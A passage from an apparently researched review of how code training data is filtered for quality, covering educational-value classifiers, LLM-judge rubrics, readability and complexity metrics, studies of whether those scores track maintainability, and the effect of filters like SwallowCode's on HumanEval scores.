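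The paper prints an example from each end of the scale. The sample with high educational value has three short functions that normalise vectors and compute distances between them. Each has a docstring, but the variables have names like `x`, `xx` and `m`. The sample with low value is the start of a class from a plugin for the Vim text editor. It sets 18 attributes to initial values. Most have descriptive names, and five have type hints. A reader would probably find the plugin code easier to follow line by line, and the plugin's maintainers need it, but it contains no algorithm for a student to learn.

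That choice was reasonable for phi-1, which was built to write simple Python functions from docstrings. Gunasekar and colleagues used the filter to teach a small model basic programming, not to find code that is easy to maintain, and they judged the filter by whether test scores improved.

Stack-Edu, a corpus of GitHub code from the AI company Hugging Face, applies the same idea to 15 programming languages. Its classifiers score each file from 0 to 5 for educational value, and the usual cut-off is 3. In *IMU-1*, Grigorev (2026) reused the classifiers with stricter cut-offs to train a small general-purpose language model, keeping Python files only if they scored above 3.75 in the first stage of training and above 4.1 in the second. The pool of educational Python shrank from 12.0 billion tokens to 1.4 billion. Grigorev lists a cut-off of 4.25 for the third stage, but the data mixture for that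 stage contains no educational Python. The paper's main comparison uses benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning, so it can't show whether the stricter cut-offs improved the model's code.

In *State-of-the-Art Small Language Coder Model* (2025), a team at Infosys started from more than 50 measures of code quality and concluded that no single method was definitive. They sorted code into high, medium and low quality by combining the Stack-Edu classifier's score with text statistics, the density of comments and docstrings, and a second model's scores for readability, explainability and complexity.

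### Rubric scorers

To build a rubric scorer, developers write down their criteria for good code. They then prompt a language model, called an LLM judge, to give each file a numerical score based on those criteria.

ByteDance used one to filter GitHub files for its Seed-Coder models, as it describes in *Seed-Coder* (2025). The prompt has four criteria:

- readability: a reasonable amount of comments, good names and consistent formatting;
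- modularity: no very long or overcomplicated functions, and a clear task for each component;
- clarity: little repetition, few debugging statements and no large blocks of commented-out code;
- reusability: no syntax or logical errors, little hard-coded data, and functionality that is complete and not too simple.

Before applying any of these, the judge has to give a zero to any file that is mostly configuration, is essentially a data file, has almost no effective logic, or was generated by a tool. For any other file, it explains its assessment and gives a rating from 1 to 10.

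DeepSeek-V2-Chat rated 222,066 files this way. ByteDance discarded the explanations and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model to predict only the ratings. It then scored all its GitHub files with the smaller model and dropped roughly the lowest 10%.

The team defends this method by arguing that hand-written rules conflict and miss things. Its example is a tidy function that has a long docstring and prints a label for a temperature. The first branch runs only if the temperature is both below 0 and above 1, which is impossible. This error would hardly affect a linter score, but a capable judge might catch it. A test gate would probably catch it too, if the file came with tests. The team also presents the method as a way to minimise human involvement. But people wrote the prompt, and "a reasonable amount of comments" is a human preference whether a program or a language model checks for it.

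Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026), in *CodeAlchemy*, use a more detailed rubric with weights:

- architecture and design: 35%;
- clarity and maintainability: 25%;
- robustness and good practices: 25%;
- educational value: 15%.

Their judge, gpt-oss-20b, must also classify the type of code, since unpolished code is more acceptable in research than in production. The conditions for a zero are broader than ByteDance's and include syntax errors, missing dependencies, severe security problems and fewer than 15 lines of non-trivial logic, though short utility files with meaningful logic are exempt. Gupta and colleagues then trained a 360-million-parameter model on the scores, using 10,000 rated files from most of their languages.

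Python files that scored 7 or more became source material for exercises, and gpt-oss-20b rewrote files that scored 4 to 6.

This rubric is the only one of these that mentions maintainability by name, but its weighting lets other qualities make up for poor maintainability. A file that scored 2 out of 10 for clarity and maintainability, which the rubric describes as cryptic and hard to maintain, and 9 for everything else would average 7.25 and clear the cut-off of 7. The prompt requires only a few sentences and one overall rating, not a number for each criterion, so nobody can check afterwards whether the judge applied the weights.

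### Where errors enter

The classifiers trained on model ratings all come out of the same procedure:

1. Sample some files from the corpus.
2. Have a large model rate them.
3. Train a small model to predict the ratings.
4. Check the small model's predictions on files it hasn't seen.
5. Choose a cut-off.
6. Score the whole corpus and keep the files above the cut-off.

The sample may leave out code that the classifier must later score. ByteDance's rated files cover 21 languages, but its corpus has 89. For the other 68, the classifier has to extrapolate from the languages it was trained on. Good style in Haskell or Prolog is very different from good style in Java, so those scores deserve less trust.

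The large model's ratings reflect its own biases. ByteDance had a model score web pages about code, and it rated shops and documentation sites highly because of their standardised formatting, while rating forums poorly even when they contained valuable material. The team noticed this bias and tried to correct it. A similar bias in scoring source files would be harder to spot, because the rubric itself rewards tidy formatting.

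ByteDance compared three possible judges, including GPT-4 Turbo, and found that their scores were consistent apart from minor disagreements over which files deserved a zero. This agreement makes it less likely that the scores depend on the quirks of one model. The scores could still be wrong, because language models trained on similar data may share the same mistaken preferences.

Training the small model adds more errors. ByteDance trained it to minimise the squared difference between its prediction and the judge's rating. Suppose the model can't distinguish between the files in a group, and the judge gave half of them a 0 for breaking a zero-score rule and the other half an 8. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is 4 for every file, so a cut-off of 3 would keep the whole group and a cut-off of 5 would drop it.

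On 1,178 test files, the scorer was off by 0.91 points on average. Some ratings are much more common than others, so a model can have a low average error by being accurate on the common ones. When the team gave each rating from 0 to 10 equal weight, the average error rose to 1.37. The scorer still had trouble identifying zeros. The team calls it reliable on both measures, and it may well be reliable enough for removing the worst tenth of a corpus. But both measures compare the scorer's ratings with those of DeepSeek-V2-Chat, so neither would reveal a mistake that the scorer shares with that larger model.

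Errors of this size matter more when the cut-off is strict. An error of 0.91 on ByteDance's scale is about 0.46 on a 0-to-5 scale. If the Stack-Edu classifier is about as accurate, which is only a guess, its typical error would be larger than the 0.35 points between Grigorev's first two cut-offs.

A strict cut-off makes false positives a larger share of the files that pass. Suppose a filter keeps only files with a top score, and 20 files out of 1,000 deserve one. The classifier gives a top score to 18 of them, but also to 3% of the other 980, or about 29 files. Of the 47 files that pass, 29 shouldn't have. A filter that drops only the worst tenth avoids this problem but leaves most mediocre code in place.

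One cut-off can mean different things in different languages. This is how Gupta and colleagues' scores for Stack-Edu files work out as percentages:

| Language | Files that scored 0 | Files that scored 7 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Markdown | 89% | 6% |
| SQL | 70% | 14% |
| Java | 30% | 40% |
| Python | 20% | 30% |
| Shell | 19% | 13% |
| Rust | 11% | 71% |

A cut-off of 7 would keep 71% of the Rust files and 13% of the shell scripts. The rubric gives 35% of the weight to architecture and favours strong typing, which suits Rust better than a 30-line script that copies some files, though Rust programmers may also be more careful. Keeping the highest-scoring third of files in each language would avoid favouring Rust, but it assumes that every language has the same share of good code.

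The zeros mostly reflect file type, since Markdown is a document format and documents without code get a zero by rule. The table also shows how far two scorers can disagree. A fifth of the Python files got the lowest possible score from a rubric that includes educational value, even though they had already passed Stack-Edu's filter for educational value.

The last step also causes a problem if the corpus is a set of model-written solutions that have passed their tests. Such a set contains hardly any configuration files or data tables, so most of the zero-score rules have nothing to remove, but the rule about trivial logic might remove far too much. The short solution for summing odd elements has one line of logic and the long one has only 11 lines below its header, so both fall short of 15 lines. Unless the judge applied the exemption for short utilities, the filter would drop concise solutions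 and keep long ones, and solutions to hard tasks would survive more often than solutions to easy ones. Developers who want to use one of these rubrics on exercise solutions should rewrite the zero-score rules first.

### Teaching value, readability and maintainability

A classifier that reproduced every rating would still measure only what the raters judged. The three pieces of code below show how much the targets can differ. The verdicts follow from the criteria and are not actual scorer output.

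The first solves a system of equations in which each unknown is linked only to its neighbours.

```python
def solve_tridiagonal(a, b, c, d):
    n = len(d)
    for i in range(1, n):
        w = a[i] / b[i - 1]
        b[i] -= w * c[i - 1]
        d[i] -= w * d[i - 1]
    d[-1] /= b[-1]
    for i in range(n - 2, -1, -1):
        d[i] = (d[i] - c[i] * d[i + 1]) / b[i]
    return d
```

This function is fast, and it is correct for the systems it is meant for. A readability model would probably give it a low score because it has no comments, few of its names are English words, and the last line of the second loop alone has ten identifiers. An educational-value classifier might score it higher, since phi-1's good example was also compact numerical code with one-letter names. The letters help a maintainer who knows the method because they match the usual notation. The main danger is that the function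 overwrites `b` and `d`, so anyone who reuses `b` for a second set of equations will get wrong answers without a warning. A one-line comment would help a lot to prevent that mistake, but longer variable names wouldn't.

The second connects the parts of a web application.

```python
from fastapi import FastAPI
from shop import auth, orders, users

app = FastAPI()
app.add_middleware(auth.CheckLogin)
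app.include_router(users.router, prefix="/users")
app.include_router(orders.router, prefix="/orders")
```

The code is easy to read and change, since a new part of the shop needs only one more line and one more import. But it teaches no algorithm, can't run without the rest of the project, and has almost no logic. It would probably do badly on phi-1's criterion and could score zero on ByteDance's rubric. *Seed-Coder* mentions short files made up of calls to other code as a case where experts disagree, because such files are also basic building blocks of software. Whether this file is good depends on things outside it, such as whether the login check covers every page that needs it. Gupta and colleagues tell their judge not to assume any missing context. That is sensible, because the judge would otherwise have to invent that context, but it means the score can't reflect how well a file fits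 into its project.

The third could come from a tutorial.

```python
import json

def load_prices(path):
    """Read product prices from a JSON file."""
    file = open(path)
    prices = json.load(file)
    return {name: float(price) for name, price in prices.items()}
```

The program is short, self-contained and clearly named, so it should score well on both readability and teaching value. But it never explicitly closes the file, and a single price of "n/a" stops it with an error that doesn't name the product. A test gate would reject it only if one of the tests used a bad file. ByteDance's criteria cover logical errors but don't mention error handling. Gupta and colleagues' criteria do, but if their judge gave the program 3 for robustness and 8 for everything else, the weighted average would be 6.75, which rounds to 7 and passes. The judge might be even more lenient if it classified the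 code as a tutorial.

Ratings of teaching value favour code that makes sense by itself and contains an idea worth learning, while readability ratings favour code that looks easy to someone with no stake in it. Both overlap with maintainability, since people have to understand code before they can change it safely. But much maintenance work is finding every place that a change affects, and a rater can't judge that from a single file or a three-statement snippet. In the sales-tax example, all of these scorers might give a good rating to each of the hundred functions that contain 1.20.

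The rubrics come closer to measuring maintainability because they penalise repetition and hard-coded data within a file, but the judge still only reads the code and predicts whether it would be hard to change. To label maintainability directly, someone would have to set a task, such as changing a tax rate, and record how long it took and what broke. Each label would take far more work than a rating, and none of these classifiers was trained on such labels.

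## Whether the scores track maintainability

A developer who filters training code by a quality score relies on three premises:

1. In human-written code, a better score goes with code that is easier to maintain.
2. The same relation holds in model-written code.
3. The relation survives when developers select code by the score.

If any of them is false, the filter may not pick out the maintainable programs among a model's samples. Selection can break an existing relation between the scores and maintainability, but the studies below test whether that relation exists in the first place.

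Few studies of these scores measure maintenance itself. Maintenance takes months and involves several people, so researchers usually show someone a piece of code and record how quickly or how well they understand it. This measures something close to what the ISO standard calls analysability, but not modifiability.

### Understanding human-written methods

Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, compared 121 metrics with 444 attempts to understand Java methods. The metrics included cyclomatic complexity and the features of the readability models in the previous section. The 50 methods came from ten well-known systems, such as Hibernate and Jenkins. The 63 participants were mostly students but included 13 professional developers, and each tried to understand up to eight methods. They could search the web and open any code that the method called.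 Once participants said they understood a method, they could no longer see it and had to answer three questions about what an identifier meant, what a call to the project's own code did, and why the method used an external component.

The team recorded whether participants claimed to understand the method, how long they took and how many questions they got right. It also combined speed and accuracy in one measure:

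timed understanding = share of correct answers × (1 − time taken / longest time for that method)

After removing metrics that largely duplicated others, the team had 73 left. Of these, 51 had no correlation with any measure of understanding, and the largest correlation for any metric was about 0.16. The statistic was Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of attempts that the metric puts in the right order minus the share that it puts in the wrong order. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.16 means that the metric puts about 58% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. One of the metrics that reached this level was the coherence of a method's vocabulary, but its correlation had the wrong sign, with participants giving fewer correct answers about the more coherent methods.

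Combining metrics helped somewhat. The best model's predictions correlated with accuracy at 0.37, but its typical error was nearly one question out of three. Time predictions were off by about two minutes, while participants took less than two and a half minutes on average.

All 50 methods had between 30 and 70 lines of code, not counting comments and blank lines. Scalabrino and colleagues chose this narrow range to avoid trivial and overwhelming methods, but it also lowers the correlation of any metric that partly measures length. The same metrics might do better on a corpus that mixes five-line and 500-line functions.

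In about a fifth of the attempts, participants claimed to understand a method and then got at least two of the three questions wrong. This is a problem for readability models because they are trained on people's impressions of code rather than tests of their understanding.

Ease of understanding and ease of change can also conflict. The researchers later showed five developers the method that participants had found easiest. One thought its repetition made it "poorly maintainable" but no harder to understand. Another said its abstract return type made the system easier to extend but the method harder to follow. Even a perfect predictor of understanding would sometimes give higher scores to code that is harder to change.

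### Cognitive complexity and its older rivals

SonarSource introduced cognitive complexity in 2018 as an improvement on cyclomatic complexity. Its early validation examined whether teams on 22 open-source projects fixed the code that the tool flagged. By that standard, about 77% of the developers accepted the measure. This is evidence that developers follow the tool's advice, but they might have followed it even if it didn't make their code more maintainable.

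Muñoz Barón and colleagues ran a more useful test by pooling data from ten earlier experiments covering 427 snippets. *An Empirical Evaluation of the “Cognitive Complexity” Measure* (Lavazza, Abualkishik and colleagues, 2022) says they found that cognitive complexity correlated with the time people took to understand code, with a combination of time and correctness, and with people's ratings. Its summary of their results doesn't mention a correlation with correctness alone.

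Lavazza and colleagues reused the data to compare cognitive complexity with six other measures: lines of code, cyclomatic complexity, depth of nesting, two Halstead measures and the Maintainability Index. Cognitive complexity correlated with understanding about as well as the older measures. Statistical models that included it were almost exactly as accurate as models without it, but neither kind was very accurate. Their predictions of comprehension time were off by about 30% on average, according to *Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2025).

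No one in the ten experiments was asked to change the code. In four of them, people worked out what a snippet would output. In the one closest to maintenance, 72 professionals looked for bugs in six C# snippets. Most of the code was also simple, with an average cognitive complexity below 4 in seven of the ten experiments. For comparison, the long solution for summing odd elements scores 7. The experiments therefore offer some evidence that people take longer over complex code, but little information about the tangled functions that a filter most needs to catch.

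### Code size as a confounder

Long functions take longer to read and usually have more branches, so a complexity score can correlate with reading time even if the branches themselves have no effect on it. *From Code Complexity Metrics to Program Comprehension* cites several studies that found a very strong correlation between cyclomatic complexity and lines of code. Others reply that the correlation comes from averaging over large amounts of code, and that individual functions of similar length vary widely in complexity.

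The standard way to remove the effect of length is a partial correlation. If c is complexity, t is reading time and l is length, the correlation between complexity and time at a given length is

(r_ct − r_cl × r_lt) / √((1 − r_cl²) × (1 − r_lt²))

Suppose complexity correlates with length at 0.9, length with time at 0.5, and complexity with time at 0.45. The numerator of the partial correlation is then 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0, so complexity adds nothing to a prediction of time based on length. If complexity correlated with time at 0.55 instead, the partial correlation would be about 0.26. In both cases, a study that reported only the correlation between complexity and time would seem to support complexity as a quality score.

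If a score mostly measures length, a developer could filter by line count instead. But controlling for length too strictly can hide faults. The long solution for summing odd elements is bad partly because it has six unnecessary lines, and a filter that compared it only with programs of the same length would not count those lines against it. Adjusting for length makes sense when comparing programs for different tasks. Between two programs for the same task, extra length is often a fault, though it may also come from useful error handling.

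Code that is longer and has a higher complexity score can still be easier to understand. *From Code Complexity Metrics to Program Comprehension* describes an experiment with two versions of a function that replaces each pixel of an image with the median of its neighbourhood. One version checks for each of the eight neighbours, and has 49 lines and a cyclomatic complexity of 18. The other adds a border of zeros around the image to avoid these checks, and has 33 lines and a complexity of 13. People found the longer version easier to understand, both by their own ratings and by the time they took to answer correctly.

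In eye tracking, readers spent about 40% less time on each repetition of a pattern than on the one before, which may explain the result. At that rate, eight repetitions take as much attention as 1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + … + 0.6⁷ blocks, or about 2.5. Cyclomatic complexity counts all eight in full, so a filter with a limit of 15 would keep only the version that people found harder. That version might still be easier to maintain, because anyone who changes the repeated check in the other version has to change it eight times.

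In another of the article's experiments, loops took about twice as long to understand as `if` statements that did the same job, and led to about twice as many errors. Loops that count down also took about 25% longer than loops that count up. Cyclomatic complexity doesn't reflect either difference.

### Problems that the scores do find

A linter can be useful without predicting how long people will take to understand a function. For example, it can report a variable that doesn't exist, which is a fault however readable the rest of the code is. Complexity metrics also correlate with defects, according to *From Code Complexity Metrics to Program Comprehension*, although no single metric works everywhere. Measures of how code has changed over time predict defects better than measures of the code itself, but a filter for newly generated programs can't use change history because the programs have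 none.

Linters also respond to some of the things that developers care about. Fakhoury and colleagues studied commits, or saved changes to a project, whose stated purpose was to make code more readable. *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues, 2024) reports that these commits notably changed complexity, documentation and size, and often improved code style and the handling of magic numbers. *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (Simões and Venson, 2025) reports that style checkers were more sensitive than two leading readability models in Fakhoury and colleagues' study. The study relied on developers' own views of what counted as an improvement, and some developers may have been following a linter when they made the change, which would make the agreement partly circular.

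Scalabrino and colleagues describe a small study by Chen and others that measured maintenance more directly. Six graduate students carried out 44 maintenance tasks and spent less effort on code with better structure, better organisation and more self-descriptive text. These qualities are broad and closer to the criteria in an LLM judge's rubric than to a count of branches, so the result doesn't validate any of the formulas.

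For human-written code, the case for removing programs with specific faults is reasonable, and much stronger than the case for ranking the remaining programs by a single number.

### Readability models on ChatGPT's code

A score may mean something different for model-written code than for human-written code. Kadam cites a comparison in which models tended to write code that was shorter but more complicated than the reference solutions. If length and complexity are less correlated in such code, a metric that relies on length to predict difficulty could fail.

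*Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* tests four readability models on 120 Java programs generated by ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, none longer than 50 lines. For each program, some of the 390 programmers in the study judged whether it was readable. The majority considered 93 programs readable and 16 unreadable, and the researchers excluded the other 11 because opinion was too evenly divided. They compared the models' classifications with the majority's using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

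| Readability model | Programs it called readable, of 120 | Correlation with programmers |
|---|---|---|
| Scalabrino's | 73 | 0.325 |
| Mi's | 82 | 0.033 |
| Posnett's | 118 | −0.036 |
| Dorn's | 77 | −0.038 |

Posnett's model uses only Halstead volume, line count and a measure of how varied the code's symbols are. All the programs were short, which probably explains why almost all of them passed.

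On human-written snippets, three of the four models had accuracies between 83% and 85%, but these figures aren't comparable with the correlations on ChatGPT's programs. Calling every ChatGPT program readable would have matched the majority of raters on 85% of them, and the correlation would still have been no better than chance. The raters also differed, since most of those who rated the human-written snippets were students, while those who rated ChatGPT's programs were mainly working programmers. With only 16 unreadable programs, a few different votes could have changed the correlations noticeably. The results are a good reason not to trust three of these models on ChatGPT's code, but they can't show that the models failed because ChatGPT wrote it.

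### How much readers disagree

Agreement among the programmers in this study was only 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. This limits how well any score can predict a verdict, because part of the verdict depends on who gives it, and no property of the code can predict that part.

The limit is possible to estimate. If two raters' verdicts correlate at r, a score can't correlate with one rater's verdict at more than about √r. For r = 0.14, that is 0.37. Averaging over k raters raises the reliability to

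kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The study had about 23 verdicts per program, which gives a reliability of 0.79 and a ceiling on the correlations of √0.79, or 0.89. These figures are rough because the formulas are meant for numerical ratings and the programmers voted yes or no. But three of the models had correlations near 0, far below any plausible ceiling, so disagreement between programmers can't be the main reason those correlations were so low.

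Disagreement between developers matters more in the test of 121 metrics, because Scalabrino and colleagues compared each metric with individual attempts to understand code. Accuracy varied slightly more between developers who read the same method than between methods that the same developer read. Someone who already knows a library may easily understand code that baffles a better programmer. A metric based only on the code can't account for such differences, so even a perfect one would have looked mediocre in that study.

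Readers with more in common may agree more. Sergeyuk and colleagues repeated the rating exercise with ten Java developers at JetBrains, who all rated the same 30 ChatGPT programs. Agreement was 0.78 on readability, 0.81 on whether the code was well divided into parts, and 0.67 on naming. The researchers suggest that a shared codebase gave the developers similar views, and that the earlier statistic may have suffered because most people had rated only a few programs.

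The new figure is an intraclass correlation, which can describe either a single rating or the average of all ten. If it describes the average, the agreement between two developers is only about 0.26 by the formula above. Even so, a team could reasonably build a filter around its own developers' preferences, though the result gives no reason to expect other teams to share those preferences. All these ratings also measure perceived readability.

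De Silva and colleagues argue that noisy ratings have made the problem look harder than it is. They trained classifiers to predict which of two snippets people would find easier, instead of predicting a score for each. The data came from the 50 methods above and Buse and Weimer's 100 snippets, all from human-written projects. Classifiers that scored each snippet separately beat naive guessing by at most 33.4% on average and often did worse. Classifiers that compared two snippets beat naive guessing by up to 137.8% on average. These gains are relative, so if naive guessing scored 0.30, a classifier with a 137.8% improvement would score about 0.71.

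This favours best-of-n selection over a fixed cut-off, since best-of-n selection compares programs with each other. However, the snippets in each pair were unrelated. Two solutions to the same task are usually more alike, so the difference between them may be harder to predict.

### Whether the next change succeeds

A more direct test of maintainability is to change the code and see whether the change works. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, did this with a framework called CodeThread. It starts from benchmark tasks in which a coding agent has to fix or extend a real software project:

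1. The researchers delete the bodies of the functions involved in the task, leaving only their names and parameters.
2. An agent writes the missing code again. The researchers keep its version only if it passes the tests for the old behaviour and doesn't already solve the benchmark task.
3. The agent attempts the benchmark task on top of its own code and, separately, on top of the original human-written code.
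4. The benchmark's tests determine whether each attempt succeeded.

The agents used Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 on four benchmarks, giving 16 comparisons. Success rates were lower on agent-written code in 12 of them, higher in three and equal in one. The largest drop was GLM 4.7's on SWE-Bench Pro, from 45.2% to 32.0%. Success rates fell more on refactoring tasks than on bug fixes.

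Patel and colleagues then asked whether static metrics could explain these failures. They found 454 cases in which an agent succeeded on one version and failed on the other. In 64.3% of them, the agent succeeded on the human-written version. For 405 of these cases, they fitted a regression to predict which version the agent would succeed on from differences in the code and several other factors. An odds ratio above 1 means that a higher value is associated with success on the human-written version.

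| Feature of the agent's first version | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity, relative to human code | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
| Cognitive complexity, relative to human code | 1.00 | 0.67 to 1.48 |
| Halstead volume, relative to human code | 1.03 | 0.69 to 1.53 |
| Lines of code, relative to human code | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
| Changed input checks or error handling | 1.83 | 1.15 to 2.92 |

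None of the four static metrics had a detectable effect. Changes to input checks and error handling did. This made-up pair of functions illustrates the kind of difference involved:

```python
def get_timeout(config):
    return config.timeout

def get_timeout(config):
    return getattr(config, "timeout", None)
```

Both functions return the timeout when it is set, and both have a cyclomatic complexity of 1. If the setting is missing, the first raises an error and the second returns `None`. Suppose the next task is to catch that error and tell the user which setting to add. The change works with the first function, but with the second the message never appears.

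The result for static metrics is less decisive than it looks. An interval from 0.53 to 1.61 allows for a fairly large effect in either direction. Complexity and length also tend to rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate in a regression. Each agent attempted each version only once, so some of the 454 differences must be due to luck, which no metric could explain. However, the static metrics for the agents' first versions had almost the same distribution whichever version won, and this comparison doesn't require separating complexity from length.

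The error-handling result relies on an LLM judge to identify the changes, though a second judge gave a similar odds ratio. When a judge traced individual failures, it linked only 20.6% of them to a change of this kind.

The agents may also have done better on human code because they were more familiar with it. The benchmarks use public projects, which may have been in the models' training data. Kadam quotes OpenAI's statement that one of the four, SWE-bench Verified, "is increasingly contaminated".

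CodeThread measures modifiability, which the comprehension studies leave out, but it uses an agent as the maintainer. Long functions and poor names may matter more to people, who can't hold as much code in mind at once. If agents will maintain the code, there is little evidence here that filtering for low complexity would make their next change more likely to succeed.

### What happens after a merge

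*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) covers 37,623 pull requests (proposed changes) to real projects, made by five commercial agents and by people. Kraishan followed 26,283 accepted ones for 90 days, counting later commits to the file each had changed most and checking whether any of those commits was a revert. Maintainability here means how much further work a change needs and whether the project keeps it.

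Kraishan doesn't test whether static scores predict these outcomes, but the averages for each agent don't suggest a simple relation. Codex and Devin both added fewer overlong lines and unfinished-work markers than people did, yet reverts followed 6.1% of Codex's changes and 14.5% of Devin's, compared with 11.5% of human changes. Claude Code wrote the most deeply nested code with the most branches per line, but its revert rate of 10.5% was statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. These comparisons are at most weak evidence, because there are only five agents and users may give each one different work. The averages could also hide a relation that exists within each agent's changes.

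Size is also a problem in this study, and Kraishan warns that it is the main confounder. Claude Code's changes had a median of 0.5 later commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for human changes, but the difference in the raw number of later commits was negligible. The median Claude Code pull request had 495 changed lines, and the median human one had 52. If each received three later commits, their scores would be 0.6 and 5.8. Dividing by size can therefore produce almost the whole difference, even if both changes need the same amount of maintenance.

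### LLM judges and surface edits

An LLM judge could in principle notice problems that metrics miss, such as a misleading name or a silent change in error handling. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration*, tested judges on 1,962 programs of known quality. They had models damage good solutions according to 45 rules. Some rules harmed only readability, for example by replacing descriptive names with single letters. Others harmed the design, for example by copying a helper function's code into every place that used it. A third group introduced bugs.

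The scale, from 0 to 5, measures how much work a program needs before it is ready for use. Programs that score 3 or more work correctly. A 5 needs no changes, a 4 needs small improvements and a 3 needs major refactoring. Nobody carried out the repairs. An experienced programmer estimated the effort in about 25 seconds per program, with access to the list of edits and reports from linters and a language model.

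The LLM judges, based on DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were moderately good at identifying programs that worked but poor at identifying which working programs were also well written. On the second task, their Matthews correlation with the correct labels was between 0.05 and 0.15, compared with 0.25 to 0.33 for simple rule-based metrics.

The metrics measure how similar a program's text is to a reference solution, and they aren't linters or complexity scores. Most of the damaged programs began as that solution or a rewrite of it, so each harmful edit tended to make them less similar. The metrics would also wrongly mark down a good program that took an original approach. The comparison doesn't support filtering by linter, because Wang and colleagues didn't test linters. Linters might have done well, since many of the editing rules create exactly the faults they look for.

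The judges' weakness still matters for filtering. They ranked the programs in roughly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.49 excluding the unrelated programs at score 0. But some of that success came from recognising bugs, and a test gate would already have removed most of the buggy programs. The judges were also too harsh. The true average score was 2.9, while the judges' averages on the same programs ranged from 1.4 to 2.4, so a cut-off chosen on the human scale would drop far too many programs. Newer models may be better, but a filter's developer would have to check.

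Simões and Venson changed 12 Java classes in three ways: deleting the comments, replacing the names with obscure ones, and refactoring to remove code smells. Nine language models then scored every version from 0 to 100, ten times each. The edits affected all nine models' scores. For the original and refactored code, the scores mostly agreed with Scalabrino's readability model. They diverged from it when the comments or names changed, because the language models reacted much more strongly to what the words meant.

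This sensitivity is an advantage when names and comments are accurate, because they help maintainers. But the judge also has to detect when they are wrong. A judge that rewarded clear wording without checking it against the code would give a high score to `remove_expired`, the earlier function that does the opposite of what its name suggests. The three edits didn't include misleading names or comments, and there were no human ratings for comparison, so it is unclear whether the judges' scores changed by the right amount.

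## What quality filters do to test scores

A quality score that measures maintainability poorly can still be useful for training. Most developers of code models judge a filter by whether it helps the trained model solve more programming problems. To measure this, researchers train two models that differ only in their code data and give both the same tests. People wrote most of the code in these experiments.

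Two sets of Python problems come up repeatedly, HumanEval and MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Programs). In HumanEval, the model gets the opening of a function, including a docstring that describes the task, and writes the rest. HumanEval+ adds more tests to the same problems. MBPP contains beginner exercises whose tests call each solution by a fixed name. Unless stated otherwise, scores below are pass@1 percentages. Each of HumanEval's 164 problems is worth 0.6 points.

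### Early results

The educational-value filter for phi-1 produced one of the larger gains. Gunasekar and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on human-written Python from GitHub and Stack Overflow. With the filter, the HumanEval score reached 17.68% (29 problems solved) after roughly 75 billion tokens of training, while the score without it levelled off at 12.19% (20 problems), even after about 200 billion tokens.

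The filter kept only about a sixth of the tokens, so the second model saw each file about twice as often, but it still did better. The gain shows that the filter suited its purpose. However, the filter favours short, self-contained functions like those in HumanEval, so the gain might not carry over to other kinds of programming.

A filter that seems sensible can also lower test scores. Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) tried several on the human-written code used to train *SantaCoder*, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Keeping only files from projects with at least five stars on GitHub clearly lowered scores. Users give stars to projects they like, so a project's star count may have little to do with the quality of any one file. Selecting files by their ratio of comments to code raised scores slightly.

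In *LLM-Assisted Code Cleaning for Training Accurate Code Generators*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2023) changed programs instead of dropping them. They had a language model take human-written contest solutions, rename the variables and split the code into smaller functions, then ran tests to check that the new versions still worked. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama on the cleaned programs improved its test results by up to 30% compared with fine-tuning on the originals. A model trained on 15% of the cleaned data also beat one trained on all of the original data.

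Because the tests held the programs' behaviour constant, the improvement probably comes from how the programs were written rather than from fewer bugs. This is good evidence that clear structure can help a model learn, although code from a language model may also be easier for another language model to imitate, whether or not people find it clearer.

### SwallowCode's filters

The most detailed comparison of filtering and rewriting comes from Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*. They built SwallowCode from human-written Python files on GitHub in four stages: a syntax check, a Pylint filter, a rewrite for style and a rewrite for content. At each stage, they further trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 50 billion tokens, of which 16% were code and most of the rest were Japanese and English text. Only the code differed between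 runs.

| Code used for training | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered files | 36.89 | 31.40 |
| Files that pass the syntax check | 37.87 | 31.10 |
| Those that also pass the Pylint filter | 39.45 | 33.17 |
| Those that also get at least 6 from an LLM judge | 39.51 | 34.02 |
| Pylint-filtered files, rewritten for style | 48.60 | 41.10 |
| The same files, rewritten again for content | 53.96 | 48.05 |

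The syntax check drops every file that Python 3.10 can't compile, which reduced the collection from about 41 million files to 37 million. The HumanEval score rose by 1.0 point and the HumanEval+ score fell by 0.3.

The Pylint filter then removed about a third of the remaining files, leaving 24.1 million. The cut-off was a score of 7.0, but Fujii and colleagues switched off several of Pylint's messages. Some depend on which libraries are installed, and others concern badly formatted names and missing docstrings for files and functions. With these settings, the two-line solution for summing odd elements, which got 0 under Pylint's defaults, would get 10.

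The filter also penalises comments. It multiplies the Pylint score by 1 − c, where c is the share of the file's tokens that are comments. These are Python's own tokens, such as names, symbols and line breaks, and a comment counts as one token however long it is. A file with a Pylint score of 10 fails only if comments make up more than 30% of its tokens, so the penalty will rarely make a clean file fail. But a file with a score of 7.5 fails if they make up more than 6.7%, and someone could get it to pass by deleting useful comments. Docstrings are not penalised because Python treats them as strings.

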